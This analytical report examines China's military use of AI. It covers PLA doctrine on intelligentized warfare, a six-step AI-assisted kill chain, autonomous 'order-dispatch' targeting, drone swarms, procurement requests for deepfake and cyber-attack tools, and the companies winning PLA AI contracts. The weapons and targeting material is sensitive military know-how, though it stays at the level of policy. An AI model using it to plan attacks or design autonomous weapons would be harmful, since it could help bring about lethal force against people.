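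In the purges, the party's civilian discipline inspectors investigated Sun and Fu, whereas the army still investigates its own officers. China therefore lacks security agencies that constantly watch each other and the army, one of the measures that Quinlivan found in the Middle East. AI could provide this monitoring cheaply. A model could search the army's procurement files, promotion records and messages for the kind of fraud that the Rocket Force's leaders hid from Xi.

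Whoever ran that system would learn the weaknesses of every senior officer. If Xi gave it to state security, a civilian agency would have unprecedented power over the army, and if he gave it to the military's own inspectors, he would be relying on the people he wanted to check. The obvious compromise would be to run it from his own office, but the purges have already reached the CMC's General Office, which is the closest equivalent he has inside the army.

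## What military writings ask of AI

PLA officers and researchers write about AI mostly as a way to find and hit targets faster. They have published a lot on radar signals, drone swarms and battle planning, but little on what the most capable general-purpose models might add to China's overall power. A theorist can call for a system years before engineers make one work, so these writings are better evidence of what the army wants than of what it has.

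### From mechanization to intelligentization

The PLA divides its modernization into three stages. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons on the scale of other major armies. Informatization connects those weapons to networks, so that they produce data and commanders can coordinate them. Intelligentization uses AI to sort the large volume of resulting data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xi named all three in 2020 as steps toward a world-class army by mid-century. The study, written for RAND, an American research institute, draws on more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 in Chinese military newspapers and in journals where PLA researchers publish.

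The third stage entered official documents gradually. In its 2015 defense white paper, the Chinese government observed that weapons were becoming more intelligent and unmanned. The next edition, the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon", as quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*. In August 2020 the National Defense University revised *Science of Military Strategy*, a core textbook for senior officers. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* found that it had details on intelligentization that the 2017 edition lacked. According to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, the PLA still had neither an agreed definition of the term nor a formal plan.

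Analysts disagree about who would gain authority in such a war. Mayer (2025), a doctoral student in business administration, argues in the short article *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the 2020 textbook presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, which would suit the chairman responsibility system. Kevin Pollpeter of the research organization CNA told Breaking Defense (2024) that PLA writings on informatization strongly favor giving authority to the lowest levels, though he thought it debatable whether that would happen. The same network could support either approach, since a link that shows a battalion commander the whole battlefield also lets Beijing monitor him.

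Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 that the army's strategy is to create "a new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. Of the writings Wang and colleagues quote, hers comes closest to describing a bid for dominance, though a lead in weapons alone would not amount to one.

### One strike, from sensor to target

In system destruction warfare, the PLA aims to attack the networks that hold an enemy force together. In multi-domain precision warfare, a newer concept for doing this, the PLA uses a network of sensors and AI to find the enemy's weak points, then hits them with whichever weapons are suitable, on land, at sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace. The military author Chai Shan described an aerial version in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, in September 2025. According to The Washington Times (2026), Chai wants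 to destroy the enemy's most important smart weapons while deepfakes and computer viruses confuse the people and software directing the rest.

Suppose the PLA wants to blind an American naval group east of Taiwan by sinking the ship whose radar protects it. Military writers call the steps from finding a target to destroying it a kill chain, and PLA-affiliated researchers are working on AI for nearly all of them:

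1. Satellites, drones and ground stations pick up signals and images. AI separates real radar emissions from jamming and works out what each radar is doing.
2. Recognition software judges whether a contact is the warship, a merchant vessel or a decoy. Other models predict what nearby drones intend to do.
3. Tracking software follows the ship as it moves, combining reports from several services.
4. A decision-support system compares the available weapons and proposes or assigns the attack.
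5. AI plans the missiles' routes and guides them in the final seconds. A drone swarm may arrive from other directions and divide the targets among its members.
6. Sensors check the damage. If the radar is still transmitting, the ship goes back on the list.

The fourth step would change command the most. Gao and Chen, from an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater, call their version "order-dispatch". It works like a ride-hailing app. Instead of assigning missile batteries to targets in advance, commanders publish a live list of targets. The system then rates each weapon's likely effect, assigns the target to the best one and completes the kill chain autonomously. They published the idea in *PLA Daily* in January 2025, although the newspaper regularly states that a human commander must make the final decision.

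Wang and colleagues think existing AI suits the early steps, such as spotting and classifying targets. They are more doubtful about tactical decisions in confused situations, where models, as of late 2025, could not reliably reason about physics, causes and consequences. The whole chain also depends on communications that an enemy will try to cut. The analyst Kania (2025) expects the PLA to enter a future war with highly resilient command systems. However, RAND found many articles on bandwidth, delays and interference, which suggests that PLA engineers do not consider the problem solved.

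There is little evidence of results. The RAND team found only conceptual discussion of faster decisions and cooperating machines in PLA publications. In January 2026, state television reported tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones, but tests without an enemy are weak evidence of how the system would perform in war. The most concrete reports were about warehouses, where units of the Army, Navy and Air Force say they use AI to manage supplies.

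### The battle brain

Some PLA researchers want AI to help run a whole battle as well as its separate parts. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, calls this goal a "battle brain" or "command brain". She reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command and control as the next development after unmanned weapons, though a distant one. Simulations would train officers who have never fought, and would also produce data for the eventual command system to learn from.

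The army has its own reasons to want such help. PLA writers complain of "five incapables", meaning officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that China has turned to AI war games and planning tools as a substitute for combat experience. An officer can practice hundreds of decisions in a simulation, but he cannot learn from it whether its designers guessed correctly how the Americans would fight.

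Researchers at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College have built an "AI commander" that leads virtual forces in war simulations. According to Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, they modeled it on human commanders, including their weaknesses, and confined it to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. For real operations, PLA writers usually propose pairing officers with AI. Iida (2022), in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that they expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with each making up for the other's weaknesses.

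The same writers have serious doubts about AI. Real combat data are scarce, especially for underwater operations and air combat, and the services measure and record their data differently. Researchers propose gathering more data, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that need less. Several worry about hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. Others warn of "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the options his software offers and misses one that would have worked. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that AI cannot take responsibility for its actions, so officers must learn its limits and know who is responsible for each decision.

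A battle brain would also be an obvious target. Scholars at the PLA Army Engineering University worry that an enemy could attack the computing centers and power plants that support military AI. By the logic of system destruction warfare, a competent enemy would attack these first.

Chinese experts had similar doubts earlier. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found that they worried about data, sensors, trustworthy AI and weak testing standards. Nouwens lists political risk and a shortage of talent as further obstacles. Better models might hallucinate less, but China would still lack records of a naval war it has never fought.

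The articles in RAND's sample rarely discuss escalation or AI that escapes human control. Three researchers at the National University of Defense Technology did warn that autonomous weapons could make military intervention more likely, but they meant intervention by a "hegemonic country", presumably the United States. Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether PLA researchers lack interest in these dangers, leave them to civilian experts or discuss them only in restricted journals. The RAND team often had only abstracts to work with and could not measure each article's influence, so the sample is a better guide to common research topics than to what senior commanders believe.

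### The Iran war as proof

In 2026 PLA writers could cite a wartime example of military AI. American forces used Maven, a Palantir targeting system that incorporates Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude, in the campaign against Iran. Such systems can identify and rank targets and recommend weapons, according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*.

A *PLA Daily* commentary called the use of AI in the Iran war a "turning point", arguing that AI had for the first time served the entire cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis through planning to assessment. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that the commentary described AI as a "core engine" reshaping warfare and pressed the PLA to adopt it faster. The regional outlet 川观新闻 stressed in *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争* that large models had entered the command center.

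This was a stronger argument than a laboratory result, because an army the PLA takes very seriously had relied on the technology in combat. But that army had air superiority and long experience of joint operations, both of which the PLA might lack in a war with the United States. AI was also missing from the five conclusions about the strikes on Iran that the PLA's media center posted in March. These included the dangers of an enemy within and the importance of self-reliance, according to The Cipher Brief's *China's Military*.

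At a Politburo study session in late July, Xi called on the military to make greater use of unmanned and intelligent systems, according to VPK.name's *Си Цзиньпин призвал армию активнее применять искусственный интеллект*, which relayed Xinhua.

### The commander who must decide

*PLA Daily* belongs to the CMC, and nothing appears in it without authorization. Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, collected more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control (Lim 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*).

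Lim searched the full text for Chinese keywords and for phrases that occurred near each other. An article counted as affirming human authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a commander instead of a machine.

| Articles in *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirm the human commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

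Most of the growth in the second row comes from the newspaper publishing more articles about AI. Articles affirming human authority rose only from about 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent of all AI articles. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, and those affirming human authority grew slightly faster. The count measures how often certain wording appears, and nobody classified the articles by hand.

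The articles give mostly professional reasons. They argue that only a commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war, and they use the language of operations more than 20 times as often as that of party control. But officers who defend the commander's role are also defending their own jobs, and Lim cautions against making too much of the ratio because in the PLA a professional argument can also serve a political purpose.

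An official newspaper shows which positions the institution has approved and kept repeating. Lim does not claim to know what officers privately believe. The newspaper's omissions show what it will not print, but officers may still have noticed those issues.

The approved position also varies in practice. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* that the PLA should use AI to automate decisions in real time. Under both Zhu's proposal and the order-dispatch paper, a commander arguably still sets the rules within which the machine acts. But if he approves a target list and software does the rest in seconds, his final authority consists mainly of activating the software.

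The doctrine that human commanders keep the final decision also limits only what machines may do. An aggressive commander can order an attack as readily as before, and with better information about where to strike.

### Would Xi replace officers with machines?

Lim connects this doctrine to the purges. Xi was removing experienced commanders while the army's newspaper was insisting they were indispensable. Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his officers drives both the purges and the push for AI, and that Xi hopes machines will make up for the people he has lost. The idea of AI as a substitute comes partly from Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who concluded from procurement requests that leaders might use decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Nouwens had similarly suggested in October 2025 that continued corruption at the top could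 prompt the leadership to seek AI-enabled command as protection against disloyalty.

Lim also suggests that Xi can tolerate empty seats on the CMC because a single plenum could have filled them. The October plenum left them empty, which fits his argument. But the army's interest in AI predates the purges. The "on the horizon" passage dates from 2019, four years before the Rocket Force's leaders were purged, and foreign armies that have had no purges are buying similar tools. Xi has not said publicly that he wants to replace generals with software. The purges may have made AI more attractive to him, but they cannot explain why the PLA first wanted it.

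Even if he does, frightened officers could spoil the plan by filing false reports. A decision-support system that uses readiness reports, supply records or personnel files is only as reliable as what people enter in them, and the precision of its output would make false entries more convincing. Lim finds that systems that rely mainly on sensors, such as those for targeting or undersea tracking, are much less exposed to this problem.

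*PLA Daily* has discussed parts of this problem. In 2018 it printed nine articles linking AI to data quality, compared with 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Mentions of fabricated data rose from six in 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. CMC disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 also warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Yet Lim found no article that connected officers' fear of the purges with the quality of the data that military AI depends on. Either the writers have not made the connection or they cannot publish it, because doing so would blame Xi's own campaign.

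The objection applies strongly to a battle brain, because its simulations would be based partly on exercises whose results officers have reason to falsify. It is weaker if Xi also uses AI to monitor officers, because they would find it hard to falsify fuel use, spare parts and satellite images consistently. The army could also be working on the problem in classified reports that a newspaper search would not find.

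### One powerful model or many narrow ones

Most of what PLA writers ask for does not require frontier AI. A program that recognizes radar modes, guides a missile or keeps a swarm in formation has to be fast, reliable and small enough to run on a weapon. A general-purpose model would be slower and harder to test. The researchers in RAND's sample study these narrow problems one at a time. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found that the army's purchasing requests also include many specialized tools, such as those for sensor enhancement and data fusion. The *PLA Daily* commentary on the Iran war recommended AI for early warning, target identification, tracking and predicting enemy intent, even though the Americans used a general-purpose model in that war.

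General-purpose models matter more for command, where staff have to read reports, compare plans and answer unexpected questions. Defense One (2025) reports that a laboratory at the People's Armed Police's engineering university has developed "Aiwu LLM+", which combines language models with other data tools to help plan tasks inside command systems. CW Pakistan describes a March 2026 paper by Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology on a language-model tool for battalion headquarters. The tool's own developers say it is already part of a working command platform.

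A few PLA thinkers have considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in every area. Rong and Hu (2025) discuss it in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Both work at the Joint Operations College, and Hu Xiaofeng designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. They argue that AGI would speed up science as well as improve existing weapons. They fear that the advantage it gives attackers could make striking first the best defense, and so raise the risk of war. They also ask whether humans could control a system more intelligent than themselves, and conclude that AI must remain under human control. They urge the PLA to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy using AGI.

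Their article filled a page of *PLA Daily* and concerns the kind of AI that a bid for dominance would need. Its English translator found no visible follow-up, as PLA writers in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek. The discussion may have continued in secret, but in public PLA writers give the army little reason to take over a frontier laboratory, since specialists at its own universities and at defense companies can build most of the narrow systems these writers describe.

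A battle brain could change that, because it would need a very capable general model and would have to learn from war plans and exercise records that the army would hesitate to show a private company. The army might only need to train an installed copy further on its own networks. If that was not enough, commanders would have a reason to ask for influence over the next model's design.

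## What the army asks suppliers for and what it has fielded

When the PLA wants AI from outside suppliers, it often publishes a notice describing what it needs and inviting bids. These notices are better evidence of its priorities than articles in its newspaper, because an office that publishes one expects to pay for the result. CSET's studies of the notices describe many small experiments and no order for a frontier model. The PLA displayed drone swarms and robot dogs in 2025 and 2026, but there is much less evidence that combat units rely on them.

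### How CSET found and read the notices

CSET's study covers more than 9,000 requests for proposal that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Most were procurement announcements, open tenders, requests for quotations or early notices that a unit intended to buy something. The army aimed them at Chinese companies, especially ones that had not sold to it before.

The researchers searched a larger collection of military purchasing documents for AI keywords and had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, judge whether each document was related to AI. They used a broad definition, counting any request that might involve AI software, hardware that could run such software, or the collection, processing or labeling of data. The 9,000 therefore include virtual reality equipment and factory automation, which makes the total a poor measure of how much AI the army buys.

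The same model translated the requests into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals. They focused on command, communications, sensing, targeting and cyber operations, and left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites to later papers.

The study does not count the requests by task, because some notices are too vague to classify and others cover several tasks, so the totals could mislead. Instead, it mentions areas where requests seemed concentrated. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the army asks for submarine detection ten times as often as for deepfakes or about equally often. Outsiders would also have difficulty checking the findings, because the notices are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

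### What the army asked for

| Purpose | One request from 2023 or 2024 |
|---|---|
| Decision support | Software that predicts how political and other events will develop |
| Targeting | Software that recognizes camouflaged people |
| Tracking ships and submarines | Recognition of underwater objects by their sound |
| Countering satellites | Tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications |
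| Deepfakes and psychological operations | A library of video, audio, images and text for making fakes |
| Surveillance | A security system with more than 1,000 cameras |
| Cyber operations | A platform that lures intruders to decoys and traces them |

Some of the decision-support systems would inform strategy as well as battlefield decisions. They would collect news, social media posts and business data from around the world to forecast unrest and political tension. CSET warns that if Chinese leaders came to rely on such software in a crisis, Washington might need new ways to signal its intentions. For instance, a model might misclassify a deterrent exercise as preparation for an attack.

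Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, which are early steps of the kill chain, where Wang and colleagues thought existing AI would work best. A few were for assessing damage after a strike.

The army showed particular interest in the sea. It asked for models of currents, fog, water temperature, background noise and routine shipping, because it must know what is normal to notice a ship or submarine that is out of place. American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. The researchers assumed the data had a military purpose because the army was the buyer, though it would also help fishing fleets and oceanographers.

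The evidence on space is weaker. The notices about tracking satellites are short, and the Chinese word for "target" can simply mean an object under observation. The researchers sometimes could not tell whether an "algorithm" for calculating orbits involved AI, and they included the doubtful cases.

Many of the surveillance requests concern the army's own bases and possibly its own people. One tool would screen the online activity of thousands of people for signs of gambling or attempts to get around internet censorship. The researchers could not tell whether these people were soldiers or civilians. If they were soldiers, the army is already buying AI to watch its personnel, as a leader worried about disloyalty might want. But detecting gambling would not reveal that a general had falsified his readiness reports. Another request was for visitor terminals that exchange information with a police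 ministry network, so the army and the police share some data.

Much of the cyber work was routine, such as spotting intruders and monitoring network traffic, but later notices refer more clearly to offense. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek and include "intelligent attack", according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

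According to CSET, the PLA's requests to suppliers emphasize countering American strengths at sea and in space. An army would want such tools if it expected to fight the United States near China's coast, and they would help it strike early once a war had begun. But better tracking of American ships would not, by itself, let China impose lasting terms on the United States.

### Small budgets and short deadlines

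Most of the requests in CSET's study had fairly small budgets, and many required delivery within three to six months of signing a contract. CSET thinks many were trial purchases. The army could buy several cheap prototypes, see which worked and drop the rest. This is a sensible way to learn about a fast-changing technology, and it gives companies that have never worked with the army a chance to prove themselves, though many notices exclude companies that have operated for less than three years.

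No one could build a frontier AI laboratory on such terms, because it needs years of funding, a permanent research staff and an enormous number of chips. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run existing Chinese models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, an Nvidia spokesman said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, more than 6,000 times as many. Nvidia has reason to play down the army's purchases because it wants to sell chips to China, but sixteen chips would be far too few even if the true requirement were a tenth of his figure.

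The small budgets may partly reflect which purchases the army makes public. CSET found no requests for major weapons systems, which the PLA certainly buys, so the open notices leave out some of its largest programs and could also leave out a secret AI program. An army trying out new suppliers would also tend to start them on small jobs.

Public notices can also conceal what the army is buying. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government records and found rented computing power, purchases through shell companies, and American chips disguised inside "domestic" servers. Adding up the chips named in the notices would therefore understate the army's computing power.

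A frontier program would still be hard to hide completely. The army would have to obtain tens of thousands of scarce chips and recruit researchers whose absence the commercial labs would notice. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, those labs, not the government, develop China's most capable models. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, which carried a Reuters investigation, reports that PLA researchers also train small models on the outputs of stronger American ones, which saves them the computing needed to build a frontier system. They would have less reason to do this if the army had its own frontier model, though a secret program might not share it with them. A large hidden program is therefore unlikely but possible.

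### From the parade ground to the unit

A system counts as deployed only when an operational unit has it for regular missions. Much of the public evidence for Chinese military AI does not show this. Requests to suppliers and parades don't prove that a system works. A manufacturer can display a drone that has never flown, and a unit can train with equipment it would not yet take to war.

The September 2025 parade in Beijing emphasized uncrewed ground vehicles, air and underwater drones, and autonomous aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. One aircraft built for such missions, the FH-97A, appeared at the Zhuhai airshow in December 2026, apparently at full size. Photographs also showed it in flight. It carried air force markings, but UA.News' *China shows apparently full-sized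 FH-97A drone in Zhuhai* (2026) cautions that these do not confirm that it has entered service.

The same manufacturer planned to show an upgrade of Hongshan, its command software for drones, ground vehicles and boats. The software is meant to combine reconnaissance reports, propose strike plans with AI and assess the results. The company planned to send commands from the airshow to a base about 2,600 kilometers away in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (2026). A successful demonstration would show only that the link works without enemy interference.

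The Atlas drone swarm system is under test. In March 2026, state television showed its drones picking out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets on a test range. The launch vehicle carried the logo of CETC, a state-owned conglomerate. One launcher holds 48 drones and one operator can control up to 96, according to Report.az's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026). In 2023 or 2024, the PLA had asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The similar number of aircraft suggests that the request was realistic, but no public evidence connects the request to Atlas.

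The army's National University of Defense Technology ran the test in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. According to NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*, a researcher there said the drones could plan their own routes and keep searching under electronic interference.

An article from CETC's research institute said that large swarms of identical fixed-wing drones can already fly in formation and divide up tasks, according to Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. It acknowledged gaps in combining air, ground and sea drones, in keeping mixed swarms working when communications fail, and in fitting swarms into operations by several military services. It also said that China is speeding up its move from small demonstrations to large-scale use. An attack on Taiwan would require much of the capability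 it lists as unfinished.

Combat units are already practicing with some uncrewed systems. Chinese aviation units have tested tactics for flying crewed and uncrewed aircraft together since at least 2024, according to a US Air Force institute cited in UA.News' *China adds drone simulations to fighter pilot training*. In the Eastern Theater, the 9th Aviation Brigade supported tests of these tactics for the J-20 stealth fighter. State television has also shown the GJ-11, a stealth drone, flying with J-20 and J-16 fighters. In the Southern Theater, young pilots now fight simulated battles with drone wingmen. This training suggests that the air force expects them to fly with drones, but it does not prove that their brigade has any.

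China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) shows ground troops training with robot dogs and small drones. In another of its videos, *When Drones Swoop* (2026), army drones practice finding and attacking an uncrewed boat. The footage does not show how much the machines do on their own, and a soldier off camera may be steering them. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that the army's robot "wolves" are more than propaganda props and that Taiwan is the most plausible place for their first real use. Training exercises support the first claim, but it is unclear whether the robots would survive an amphibious landing.

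**In service.** PLA units already have ordinary drones, but the clearest cases of AI in regular use are the warehouse software and, if its developers are right, the planning tool for battalion headquarters. The Sichuan, an assault ship that can launch drones, began sea trials in November 2025, according to Al Bayan's *200 طائرة في شبكة واحدة… الصين تفتح باب "الحرب الآلية*. Sea trials come before regular service, and the ship's electromagnetic catapult doesn't show what software its drones will run.

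The army's requests also include technologies that are hard to display in public. The army can show off a drone in a parade, but not software that identifies submarines by sound, so it could have deployed some of the most useful tools on CSET's list without outsiders noticing. CSET does not know which requests led to a working product, or which of those products the army adopted.

ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that the PLA may be preparing for an advanced form of uncrewed warfare that does not suit current battlefields, where cheap weapons wear the enemy down. It acknowledges that China's approach may prove better over time.

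The army's habits of command could also waste the speed that its software offers, because an officer whose software finds a ship in seconds may still have to wait an hour for permission to fire. An October 2026 commentary in *PLA Daily* complained that slow, layered approval had made units miss chances to strike in recent wars. It proposed giving frontline troops more freedom to decide as soon as a sudden threat appeared and withdrawing that freedom once the danger passed, while keeping strategic and campaign operations under central command, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026).

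### Holder, shaper or user?

The requests contain no sign that the PLA has frontier AI. If the PLA directed a leading lab, it would not need to ask outside suppliers to install that lab's published model on its servers. The PLA does have some narrower technology, such as the swarm algorithms developed at its own university.

The PLA shapes the specialized tools it orders, for example by specifying what a sonar program must detect and when it must be ready. These contracts are too small to give the PLA similar influence over DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models serve a large civilian market. A company is unlikely to redesign its next model to win a six-month military contract.

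One hint of closer ties appears in a November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. An annex covers the Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, the AI developer also known as Z.ai. People associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the military and Zhipu, but did not describe what was discussed. The visitors may have been influencing Zhipu's research, or they may equally have wanted help with a product, since the army had sought Zhipu's models for one of its office networks in October 2024. Part of the committees' evidence may be in a classified annex.

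Judging by the public record, the PLA uses frontier AI models that civilian companies develop. Like the police, it can keep the copies it has but depends on those companies for better ones, and the companies answer to civilian regulators and the party.

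## Who builds the army's AI, from contract awards

Award notices show which suppliers the army chose after requesting bids. Among suppliers that won at least two of the PLA's public AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, state-owned companies received most of the money, while smaller companies that declare no state owner won the most contracts. The labs behind China's leading general-purpose models have little visible role.

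### What military-civil fusion was meant to fix

For decades, a small group of state-owned companies made nearly all of the PLA's major weapons. The army usually awarded contracts without competition, so the companies had little reason to become more efficient. In 1978, Deng Xiaoping encouraged them to make civilian goods as well, which was supposed to help both the companies and the wider economy.

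Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a central part of his defense policy. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), Deng wanted weapons makers to help the civilian economy, whereas Xi wants the two sectors to strengthen each other. Civilian companies and universities are supposed to pass technology to the army and compete for its contracts, which would also put pressure on the old suppliers.

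The party created the fusion commission in January 2017 to make ministries, companies and the army work together. Its office handles the daily coordination.

Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear but find that the goals have not changed. One plausible reason is that Washington cited the term when restricting Chinese students and companies. The term has not disappeared within China, where the president of Shanghai Jiao Tong University promoted his university's work on fusion in a 2022 speech.

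### Many small vendors, a few large ones

McFaul and colleagues at CSET studied 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched for the notices with keywords and a language model, much as CSET searched for the army's requests, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. The keywords for project titles included "data", "server" and "simulation", so the set probably contains some ordinary computing contracts.

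The notices name 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. When subsidiaries' contracts are credited to their parent organizations, 338 organizations have two or more awards. These 338 are classified by what they report about themselves. State-owned enterprises report state ownership or oversight by another state-owned company. Research institutions are universities and laboratories outside those companies. Nontraditional vendors are companies that report no state ownership.

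| Type | Vendors | Awards | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 (12%) | About 410 (26%) | $242.9 million (63%) |
| Research institutions | 55 (16%) | 423 (26%) | $43.4 million (11%) |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 (72%) | 764 (48%) | $100.8 million (26%) |

The percentages are shares of the totals for these 338 organizations, and the figure of about 410 awards is an estimate based on the average contract value. State-owned enterprises averaged $747,340 per contract, more than four times the average for either of the other groups. Research institutions' share of the money is probably understated, because 36 percent of their notices give no value, compared with just over 20 percent of the companies' notices.

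The sums are small for an army of this size. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent, although the study's text gives 16 percent. The published value rose by 12.5 percent.

McFaul and colleagues also found that state-owned enterprises won 63 percent of the contracts they bid on and the other two groups won 61 percent, which seems to contradict the common view that state companies face little competition. But each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the data omit companies that ranked fourth or lower. If newcomers finish outside the top three more often, their real success rate is lower.

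Public award data contain no classified purchases, though public contracts may lead to some of them. A company that does well on a small public job can gain access to invitation-only or sole-source contracts, which may pay better than civilian work. Small public awards to nontraditional vendors may therefore understate what some of those companies later earn from the army.

### The conglomerates

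The central government, not the army, owns the large defense conglomerates that build the PLA's weapons, and a State Council agency acts as their shareholder. The industry ministry oversees the defense industry, according to the US-China Business Council's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)* (2020). The PLA is a powerful customer because hardly anyone else in China can buy a missile or a warship.

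| Conglomerate | Main military business | Known AI-related work |
|---|---|---|
| CETC | Radar and other electronics | 90 contracts; command systems and drone-swarm software |
| CASC | Missiles and space systems | At least 26 contracts; drones with AI functions, drone simulators |
| NORINCO | Tanks, artillery and other land weapons | At least 26 contracts |
| AVIC | Military aircraft | At least 26 contracts |
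| CSSC | Warships | At least 26 contracts |
| CASIC | Missiles | Partnerships with Tsinghua University and the software company PIESAT |

CETC matters most for AI because it makes the systems that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. It advertises separate command systems for the army, navy and air force, and a joint system for all three. Its Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering describes itself as China's first research institute for automated command systems and sells products meant to help officers make decisions. One of the institute's five contracts, for a system to gather and use big data, was worth $5.1 million, 30 times the average award to a nontraditional vendor. Another CETC institute, the 54th, won seven contracts, including one for algorithms that combine data from different sources.

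Research institutes and laboratories under state-owned enterprises won 121 AI contracts worth $132.9 million, more than half of the total for all state-owned enterprises. If the PLA is building a battle brain with outside help, these institutes and laboratories are the most likely builders.

CASC's AI work is mostly in drones. Its subsidiary Rainbow, a leading maker of military drones, won four contracts, including one to measure how well a sensor package on its Rainbow-4 detects objects. Another subsidiary, Feihong, develops drones with AI functions and won six contracts. Several of the two companies' projects are simulators, which train operators but do not make drones more autonomous.

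McFaul and colleagues describe the defense sector as historically inefficient, and some of its habits seem especially bad for software. AI software needs frequent changes as users find faults, while a warship can follow a design settled years earlier. A company that expects the next contract anyway has less reason to make software changes quickly. CETC's dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries could add to the problem by making it harder to share the data and code that a joint command system needs from all the services. These causes are likely but untested, and CETC's 90 contracts show that the army still trusts it with this work.

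### Newcomers with old connections

Most nontraditional vendors are young and small. Two-thirds of them opened after 2010, and 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the amount that shareholders have committed to invest. They usually sell a narrow range of products.

The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for decision support. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that took part in government surveillance programs in Xinjiang and Tibet. The United States restricted exports to iFlytek in 2019. In 2021 iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership were iFlytek executives, so it is unclear whether the sale separated the two companies in practice.

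Sichuan Tengden has similar ties to the old defense industry. Its founder had been a deputy director of an AVIC aircraft design institute, where he helped design two fighter jets. He started the company in 2016, and two provincial-level governments soon invested heavily in it. Tengden sold the Rocket Force its TB-001 drone, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. It is one of the first companies outside the state-owned group known to have supplied the PLA with a complete military system. The sale is a success for military-civil fusion, but Tengden's expertise came from a state conglomerate and much of its money from the state.

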